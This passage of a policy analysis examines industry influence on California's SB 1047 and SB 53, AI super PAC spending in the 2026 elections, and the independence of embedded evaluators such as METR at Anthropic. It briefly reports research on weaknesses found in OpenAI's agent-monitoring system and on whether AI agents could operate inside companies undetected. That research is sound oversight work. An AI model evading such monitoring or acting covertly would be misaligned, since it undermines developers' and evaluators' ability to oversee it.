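| Drop identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing | Not addressed | No such checks |

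In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company wanted. He said the company now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a description that leaves out this letter. Calling Anthropic a supporter of the bill would be just as misleading, since the letter set out the pros and cons without asking Newsom to sign.

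A fund run by Tallinn, a large Anthropic investor, recommended more than $1 million for the Center for AI Safety in 2024. The center's advocacy arm still sponsored the bill that Anthropic would not support as written, and so wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did. This case is some evidence against the view that Anthropic's shareholders control the safety groups.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California Governor Newsom's reasons for opposing the bill were different from Anthropic's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computation, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on what a better law would look like.

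One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. She also co-founded World Labs, an AI company that Andreessen Horowitz has funded. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy left World Labs and other companies out of its author details. Li's tie to World Labs was a clear conflict of interest, but the group's report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation of developers' safety practices, rather than simply repeating the industry's requests.

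The early version of SB 53 was closer to that report than the final one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million. They also kept developers' assessments of the risks from models used internally out of public view, and the state gets only confidential summaries.

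The opponents were mainly business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. All three opposed the bill unless it was amended further. The sponsors disagreed with them. If the loss of the audits harmed the public, companies caused that harm by lobbying legislators through their trade associations, and safety groups were among those who lost.

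Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) preferred SB 53 to its predecessor because SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". The company also worried that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it.

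Anthropic also said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Critics could cite this as a clear example of a company supporting a law that requires what it already does. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals. Before SB 53, any of these companies could have dropped its framework without breaking a law. Now a large developer must keep one, follow it and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change, although it can still choose a weak framework.

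In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic listed three essentials for a good law, including a strong incentive to make safety plans effective, such as liability for catastrophes. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their published plans but adds no new liability for bad plans. Anthropic accepted less than it had called essential, presumably because it preferred a modest law to another veto.

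Encode made a similar compromise. It first backed a bill with audits and the power to stop a release, then a law based mostly on disclosure. The veto of the first bill explains this change at least as well as donor influence does. SB 53's registered supporters also included Redwood Research and The Midas Project, which share funders with other safety groups, but the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, were on the same list. Even without the groups linked to Anthropic's investors, the coalition was broad.

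### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The sharpest conflict-of-interest dispute over SB 1047 involved Gray Swan AI, which sells software for testing AI models and protecting them from attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded the company and owned shares in it.

Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, pointed out that a law requiring audits could create customers for such a company. Hendrycks responded that month by giving up his shares. He said he would stay on as an unpaid adviser, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their own motives were equally pure.

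Pirate Wires was right that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. A person who helps promote a mandatory safety check should not own part of a company that might profit from it, and Hendrycks would have done better to sell his shares before a journalist raised the matter. Giving them up did remove his direct financial interest.

The claim that Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan shaped his views is much harder to support. He had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI for years, and in 2023 his centre organised a public statement comparing them to pandemics and nuclear war. Gray Swan was not a frontier developer, so any private gain would have gone to the auditing business. Zico Kolter, another of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, the same month that OpenAI came out against SB 1047. Hendrycks also advised another developer, Elon Musk's xAI, for a symbolic salary of one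 dollar. Musk supported the bill, but there is no sign that he influenced its sponsors.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also put pressure on groups they don't fund. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, a co-founder who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. Its lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plans.

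Encode was one of them. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said he was working to get SB 53 passed in August when a sheriff's deputy delivered the demand to his home. It covered his private messages with legislators, students, former OpenAI employees and others, as well as documents about the bill.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding opposition to its plans. Encode said he was not. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that his group had no money from Musk either, and that insurers had refused to cover it because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

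Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reasonable ground for asking about Musk's money, but it did not explain why the company needed Encode's correspondence about a state safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena takes far more time and legal fees for a small charity to answer than for a company to send. The charity may then hesitate to criticise the company again. That could also weaken a law, even if the company has no allies in any think tank.

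### The money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 the argument over state AI laws had spread to congressional elections, partly because Congress could override those laws. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the group $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. In February, the group planned to spend $125 million over the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

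Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Most safety think tanks refuse direct company money of this kind. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was up to a quarter of its funds.

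When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, a limit the February announcement had not mentioned. The limit matters less than it seems to because Public First Action is tied to three super PACs (Axios, 2026), and if Anthropic pays for the network's policy work, other donors' money is free for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the election side.

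The largest fight was over Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little sign that voters sided with Leading the Future on AI policy.

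Not all of the companies' employees donated as their bosses did. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. So Brockman's donations are a poor guide to what people at OpenAI wanted, although he has much more money than they do.

After the primaries both networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among these races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

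By Fortune's count, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. That tally combines the two industries, so it cannot show the results of AI spending alone.

These losses don't show that voters oppose or support safety laws. Democrats did well generally that night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger about data centres. Super PAC spending was also lopsided. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Still, the results give little support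 to the idea that AI companies can buy the legislators they want. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Capture through fear

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading, and Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

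Amodei answered a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He said the company preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He noted that the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good reply for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it is less convincing for one that wants to train a rival model, since it is not a customer in the same way.

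Sacks, a venture capitalist, also had a financial interest in AI, and the White House had given him a waiver from conflict-of-interest rules for his remaining AI investments. That doesn't make him wrong, but investors who complain about barriers to entry often own shares in companies trying to enter the market.

Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir, made a similar charge in September 2026. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* quotes him as saying that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce an oligopoly that controls policy. He objected to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules.

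Lonsdale owns shares in Anthropic and said he was proud of them. He would profit if regulation protected Anthropic from competition, so his criticism is more credible than an ordinary rival's. But his firm, 8VC, also invests in other technology companies. He portrays OpenAI and Anthropic as allies, although OpenAI's president was one of the main donors to the campaign against stricter state laws.

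Anthropic had denied the charge again when it announced its first gift to Public First Action, saying that the policies it supported would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). Lansing quotes a passage from the documents for Anthropic's share offering in which the company warns investors that rules it supports could raise its costs or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect, and the text of the laws is better evidence.

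### Who pays for compliance

A new company with no revenue might spend $150 million on computation to train a model above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on that company, including the outside audit. If the model caused serious harm, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the computing cost, or $15 million. SB 53 does not require the same company to have a safety framework, but the company must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

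A developer with $5 billion in revenue must meet all of SB 53's requirements, but the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue. Paying staff to write and follow the required framework probably costs far more than the fine. The leading companies were already doing much of this work, so the law's extra cost to them is modest.

The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 therefore eased the burden on both new competitors and the largest companies. That fits weakened rules much better than barriers to entry. SB 1047 had also protected most small firms. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that a company modifying someone else's model was covered only if it spent at least $10 million. Anthropic had asked for a threshold of at least that size.

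Opponents of SB 53 made the request that most resembled Stigler's theory. The three business groups complained that the bill based its rules on a developer's size instead of the danger of its model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with a powerful model. Taken literally, their complaint was a request to extend the bill's duties to small firms. They may have made the argument mainly to stop the bill, but it has some merit on safety grounds, since a model is no less dangerous because its developer earns little. The governor's working group had also warned against cut-offs based on developer size. However, an exemption that protects competition will always leave some risky models under lighter rules, and Anthropic itself conceded that the computation threshold might miss powerful ones.

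New York's law also lost most of its penalties before the governor signed it, which fits the same pattern. Illinois's law fits less well because it requires the audits that California's legislators removed. Only large developers will have to pay for these audits.

Anthropic's newer proposals could change this assessment. In July 2026 the company said transparency alone was no longer enough, and that governments should be able to verify developers' safety claims and slow or block dangerous releases. Lansing describes a bill Anthropic has been quietly promoting in Congress, which would let the government stop a release that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. She finds that threshold shocking, but SB 53 uses the same number to define a catastrophe. A power to block releases is closer to a licence than anything in the four state bills. Whether it kept out new competitors would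 depend on how many developers had to prove their models safe before release, and on who paid for the tests.

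## METR inside the companies it assesses

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Since October 2026, some of its staff have worked inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's.

METR started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, and became independent in December 2023. METR's *Updates* page shows that in September 2023, the month Anthropic released the first responsible scaling policy, it published an outline of what such a policy should contain. METR says it had prototyped the underlying idea of strengthening safeguards as tests show a model becoming more capable, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. METR therefore assesses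 companies partly against a kind of policy it helped to invent, which gives it some stake in the reputation of such policies.

Ajeya Cotra, who sat on GovAI's advisory board while working for Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute donates to it. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. Officials in three jurisdictions therefore get advice from an organisation that needs permission from the companies it assesses to do much of its work.

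### From Amodei's essay to six people at Anthropic

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) set out a plan for slowing the improvement of AI models. As a first step, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei named METR as an example of such evaluators and committed Anthropic to the step at once. He also called on governments to require it of other developers.

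He argued that a promise to slow down is worth little unless somebody outside the company can check it. He pointed to a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

The comparison is only partly right. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, and the agency that employs them can order changes or impose penalties. METR has no such powers. But bank supervisors normally keep their findings confidential, while METR publishes its own, so the public may learn more from METR.

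Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

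METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. This protection is valuable because readers can treat a conclusion with more caution when they know important evidence is missing, and a company that removes too much will look as if it has something to hide.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the commitment as permanent. But Anthropic made it voluntarily and no law requires the company to keep it, so it can presumably end the access at any time. The embarrassment of breaking such a public promise is some deterrent, but a weaker one than a statute.

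The new terms are still better than METR's earlier ones, as three pieces of its work from 2026 show.

| Work | What METR could publish | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four developers, covering February and March | A public report that no company had to approve | Removal of its own non-public information; the option to leave the project without anyone knowing |
| Summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, September | A text for Anthropic's own document about the model | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the result |
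| Embedded assessment of Anthropic, October and November | Its conclusions, and whether missing evidence mattered to them | Removal of information in agreed categories |

METR has also worked inside OpenAI. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new ones. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These were short visits with a single task, so they gave METR much less chance to observe how a company makes decisions. Other developers may follow Anthropic's example, since companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

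### The evaluator that Anthropic pays

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator before it named METR. Under the partnership, announced on 18 September, Accenture will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

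Anthropic will fund the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic deserves credit for being open about this, but a company worth more than a trillion dollars could have paid into a fund managed by someone else without waiting for a government to set one up.

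A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out requirements for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence. An evaluator should hold no shares in the company it assesses and should not depend on that company financially or operationally.

Accenture fits these criteria badly. According to Stanciuc, it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies created a business group to sell services built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but if its evaluators concluded that Claude was unsafe, they would be criticising a product that thousands of their colleagues recommend to clients.

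Faculty, the London AI company in which Tallinn once held almost 9 per cent, will lead the work as part of Accenture. Campaigners objected earlier when another Accenture business, Intellera, helped to run the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Accenture now has a commercial interest in AI and a contract to assess one of the companies that code covers. Critics of the safety movement have focused far more on METR, whose financial ties to Anthropic are much weaker.

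Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A wider range of evaluators would help, but Anthropic would still choose them.

### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, published the most detailed criticism days after Amodei's essay. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, for several reasons.

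Gyges starts with friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have such "strong social ties", and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the job. Accountants may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and the same concern applies to managers who control an auditor's career.

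METR's origins strengthen this point. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's centre, and Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works on Anthropic's safety framework. None of this shows that METR's evaluators go easy on friends, but auditors have rules about such ties because outsiders, and often the auditors themselves, cannot tell when friendship has affected a judgement.

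Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. The six METR employees at Anthropic are roughly a sixth of METR's staff, but they could follow only a fraction of what happens there. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* also quotes a passage, apparently by someone at METR, that calls it and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development.

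METR can fix this problem more easily than the others. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months. But the money will not immediately produce experienced evaluators, and many of the people with the right skills already work for developers.

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and METR's staff know it could do so if they became too difficult. Anthropic could instead have signed a contract that gave an auditor enforceable powers. The revocable access may be the most serious problem, though Gyges considers it the least important. Better hiring and stricter rules on friendships would reduce the other problems, but even an evaluator with no friends in the industry would have to consider that the company could end the arrangement.

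Gyges goes too far in accusing Amodei of a "malicious lie". Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, and did not claim that METR had a bank regulator's powers. METR had also been frank about its limits in a forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". The embedded work came after that post and is closer to an audit than METR's earlier work, but METR still can't order a company to do anything.

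In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but raises the broader question of whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company winning the race. Amodei has since asked for legislation, which partly answers this objection, but in the meantime Anthropic has chosen who checks it and on what terms.

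### Who pays for METR

Bass's financial accusation against METR is that it cannot risk disrupting the growth of the Anthropic shares he attributes to Good Ventures. Gyges makes a more careful version of the accusation, based on specific grants and the free services METR gets from developers.

METR's ban on company money extends to donations that any employee of a frontier developer makes or directs, so it cannot benefit directly from the gifts that Anthropic's staff have promised to charity. It lists many of its supporters:

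- The Audacious Project, a funding initiative that is part of the conference organisation TED, provided METR's first large institutional grant.
- Foundations include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.
- Individual donors include people at the trading firm Jane Street and Dylan Field, a technology entrepreneur.
- Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden pass on money pooled from several donors.
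- The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR.

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. The list ends with "many others", so it is incomplete, but it is hard to reconcile with Bass's claim that one foundation's Anthropic shares keep METR operating. The Audacious Project alone raised about $17 million for METR's part of a joint project with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

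Some of METR's money comes from Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and perhaps through Longview. METR's ban covers developers' employees but not their outside investors, so it would not stop him from giving far more.

Gyges adds that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had paid for, and suspects, but admits having no proof, that Coefficient always intended the money for METR. Even if the whole sum was part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it was about 14 per cent of the total. That is a significant share, but too small to support Bass's description of METR as being on Anthropic's payroll. METR could settle most of the argument by publishing how much each large donor gives.

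Free computing is a more direct tie. Developers sell access to their models by the token, a small piece of text, and they give METR large numbers of tokens for free. Gyges points out that these may be worth millions of dollars. An evaluator needs access to the model it is testing, and it would be strange for METR to pay a company for the chance to criticise it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes it somewhat dependent on the companies for its everyday work. By Anthropic's criteria, this kind of dependence is a reason for concern. METR could reduce it by paying the normal price for the tokens it uses outside evaluations.

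### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviews are the best available evidence of how METR treats a company it relies on.

METR's harshest review appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

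METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence, including its own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic could have led with the agreement and put the survey's faults in an appendix.

METR also published two versions of that review, one of the report as first received and one of the text with Anthropic's expected changes, and told readers to use the first. METR (2026) had followed a similar procedure in March, when it reviewed another Anthropic report and explained the differences between the two versions. Publishing both versions stops a company from quietly correcting its mistakes and then pointing to a favourable review. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold some evidence from the public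 report.

The pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 was less reassuring. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran few tests of its own and had access to the model for ten working days. It disclosed all of this, along with Anthropic's right to edit the summary. But a reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation" would expect a more thorough assessment.

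The first results of the embedded work came on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic listed on the stock market. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that they could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

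The review also showed that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders could not have found this gap without an evaluator who had read both versions.

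Someone who shares Bass's suspicions could answer that the finding may have helped Anthropic's share price, because investors like to hear that AI is speeding up its research. That is possible, but it is much harder to see how Anthropic would gain from an evaluator telling investors and regulators that the company had understated a risk indicator and might have missed its own warning level.

The public had to take much of the accompanying assessment on trust, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The reason is sensible, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but outsiders cannot check whether it applies to each item removed.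 METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it was free to state its main conclusions about risk.

### What METR left out to keep companies' cooperation

METR itself has provided the clearest evidence that dependence on companies has affected it. In early 2026, it ran a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether AI agents inside those companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states in a footnote that METR needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions.

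Until it approved the release of its information, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth saw the early findings and left. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging what companies wanted to remove, and it avoided inviting safety comparisons between them. Officials and customers might want those comparisons, and the weakest company would have the most reason to prevent them.

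METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. Any careful author would do the same, but METR may have been less strict with weakly supported claims that made a company look good.

METR stands by its conclusions and says the trial was not designed to provide "robust accountability". It also gained from the compromise, since earlier agreements had let companies approve certain reports before publication and this one did not. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

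This admission comes closer to passing the second test than anything known about GovAI or Tallinn's grantees, because the people who made the decisions say that a tie to companies changed what METR published. The change was modest and, on METR's account, did not alter any conclusion about risk. The pressure came from the need for access, which no rule about donations would remove. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and other organisations that depend on companies' goodwill have probably made similar compromises without saying so.

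### If the law requires outside assessors

Gyges finds it strange to call the arrangement with METR regulatory capture, because METR was never a regulator. That is correct for now, and there is no rule yet for the third test to apply to. But governments are starting to require outside assessment. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the EU, through its code, already asks companies to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models.

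Amodei wants a law that goes further. In June he called for compulsory testing, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's lead. His later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law. Such a law could burden a new competitor that had to pay for anything like the programme Anthropic is building with Accenture. The burden would be much smaller if a public fund paid and the law applied only to companies with very large revenues.

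In March 2025 METR asked for similar rules, advising the US government to prepare to require outside oversight of developers' plans above a certain scale. Its position partly resembles that of Dan Hendrycks, who promoted compulsory audits while he owned part of a company that might have sold them. METR's conflict of interest is milder because it has no owners to enrich and does not charge developers, but such a law would still bring it more donations, access and influence. It might gain influence even without doing any of the audits, because it has offered to help governments and other auditors use tests that it designs.

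There are also too few evaluators. Placing six METR employees at each of the four companies in its trial would take 24 people, about two-thirds of the staff it had in September. The EU's code exempts companies from its testing rule if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage could weaken the rule even if no one lobbies against it.

If a law lets developers choose among a handful of assessors, each assessor will know that a developer can pick a more agreeable one next time. METR made concessions to keep companies' cooperation without being paid, and a firm that needed the fees would have more reason to make them. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by having a regulator appoint the assessor for a fixed term, with a legal right of access and funding from an industry-wide levy. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on public support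 for embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. The most important detail will be whether a company could still dismiss an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

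## The conflict-of-interest rules compared

An organisation can deal with a conflict of interest by forbidding the tie, excluding the person who has it from the decision, or disclosing it to readers. GovAI's written rules rely mainly on recusal, and METR's on refusing certain kinds of money. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside testing of AI models, relies mainly on disclosure.

| Tie or safeguard | GovAI | METR | AEF-1 |
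|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Does not "currently" accept it | Has not accepted any | The company under test must not control the evaluator financially |
| Gifts from company employees | No specific rule | Refuses them | Disclosure as a potential conflict |
| Free computing credits | No specific rule | Accepts them | Disclosure as a potential conflict |
| Staff shares and family ties | Recusal if the conflict is moderate or strong | "Reasonable person" test | Disclosure of direct shareholdings, including a spouse's |
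| Recent or prospective jobs | Recusal if the conflict is moderate or strong | "Reasonable person" test | A question about current jobs only |
| Funders' shareholdings | No specific rule | No ban | Donors' stakes can stay undisclosed |
| Recusal | Yes, with silence for strong conflicts | Reduces conflicts "where possible" | Evaluators must publish and follow a policy of their own |
| Public disclosure | Names its main funders | Names many funders and reports remaining conflicts | A checklist of questions about each evaluation |
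| Enforcement | Internal | Internal | Voluntary |

CSER's researchers are employed by the University of Cambridge and covered by its general staff policy. They must declare outside interests that could conflict with their university work, normally to the head of their department. This rule suits a professor who owns part of a company, but it fits CSER less well because the largest financial interest connected to the centre belongs to a donor, Jaan Tallinn, rather than a staff member.

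Coefficient Giving's conflicts arise mostly when it chooses grantees. When it recommended the 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed Holden Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's staff, and few funders disclose that much. Its main donors have been less open about their Anthropic shares.

### GovAI's rule of recusal and silence

GovAI asks its staff and affiliates to stand aside from any decision in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. Those with a strong conflict should also avoid giving any opinion or other input that could plausibly bias the decision.

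The requirement to stay silent during discussion is the best part of the policy, because a person who leaves only for the vote may already have persuaded everyone else. If GovAI had been deciding in 2023 whether to publish a paper critical of DeepMind, Allan Dafoe, as a DeepMind manager, would have had to stay out of both the discussion and the decision.

The policy is vague about when this applies. It doesn't define "moderate" or "strong", or say who decides between them. Presumably the director, Ben Garfinkel, does, since he has the final say on most matters. The rule covers "decisions", which is clear enough for hiring someone or approving a paper. But writing a paper involves hundreds of small judgements about emphasis and wording, and a conflicted author could make them all before any such decision came up. The policy also doesn't require GovAI to record recusals, so outsiders can't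 tell how often Dafoe recused himself.

GovAI's funding rule covers all for-profit organisations, so it is broader than a ban on money from AI companies. But it doesn't cover individual donors, such as an Anthropic engineer who gives part of their salary. For those donations, GovAI has only a general promise to refuse money that might compromise its work, and GovAI itself decides whether that promise applies, even though it has an interest in accepting the money.

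GovAI's online copy of the policy was badly out of date in May 2026. It still described Effective Ventures as GovAI's legal home and Dafoe as chair of the advisory board, though both arrangements had ended in 2024. It also listed the Long-Term Future Fund and the Waking Up Foundation as funders, but GovAI named neither among its institutional funders for 2025. These errors mostly make GovAI look less independent than it is, so they don't look like a cover-up, but they do suggest that staff were not consulting the page when a conflict came up. GovAI may well have a newer internal policy, which would be easy to publish.

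### Company money, employees' gifts and free tokens

METR's rule on donations has become stricter. In an earlier appeal for funds, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses all gifts from AI company employees, at a time when Anthropic's stock market listing has given many employees more to donate.

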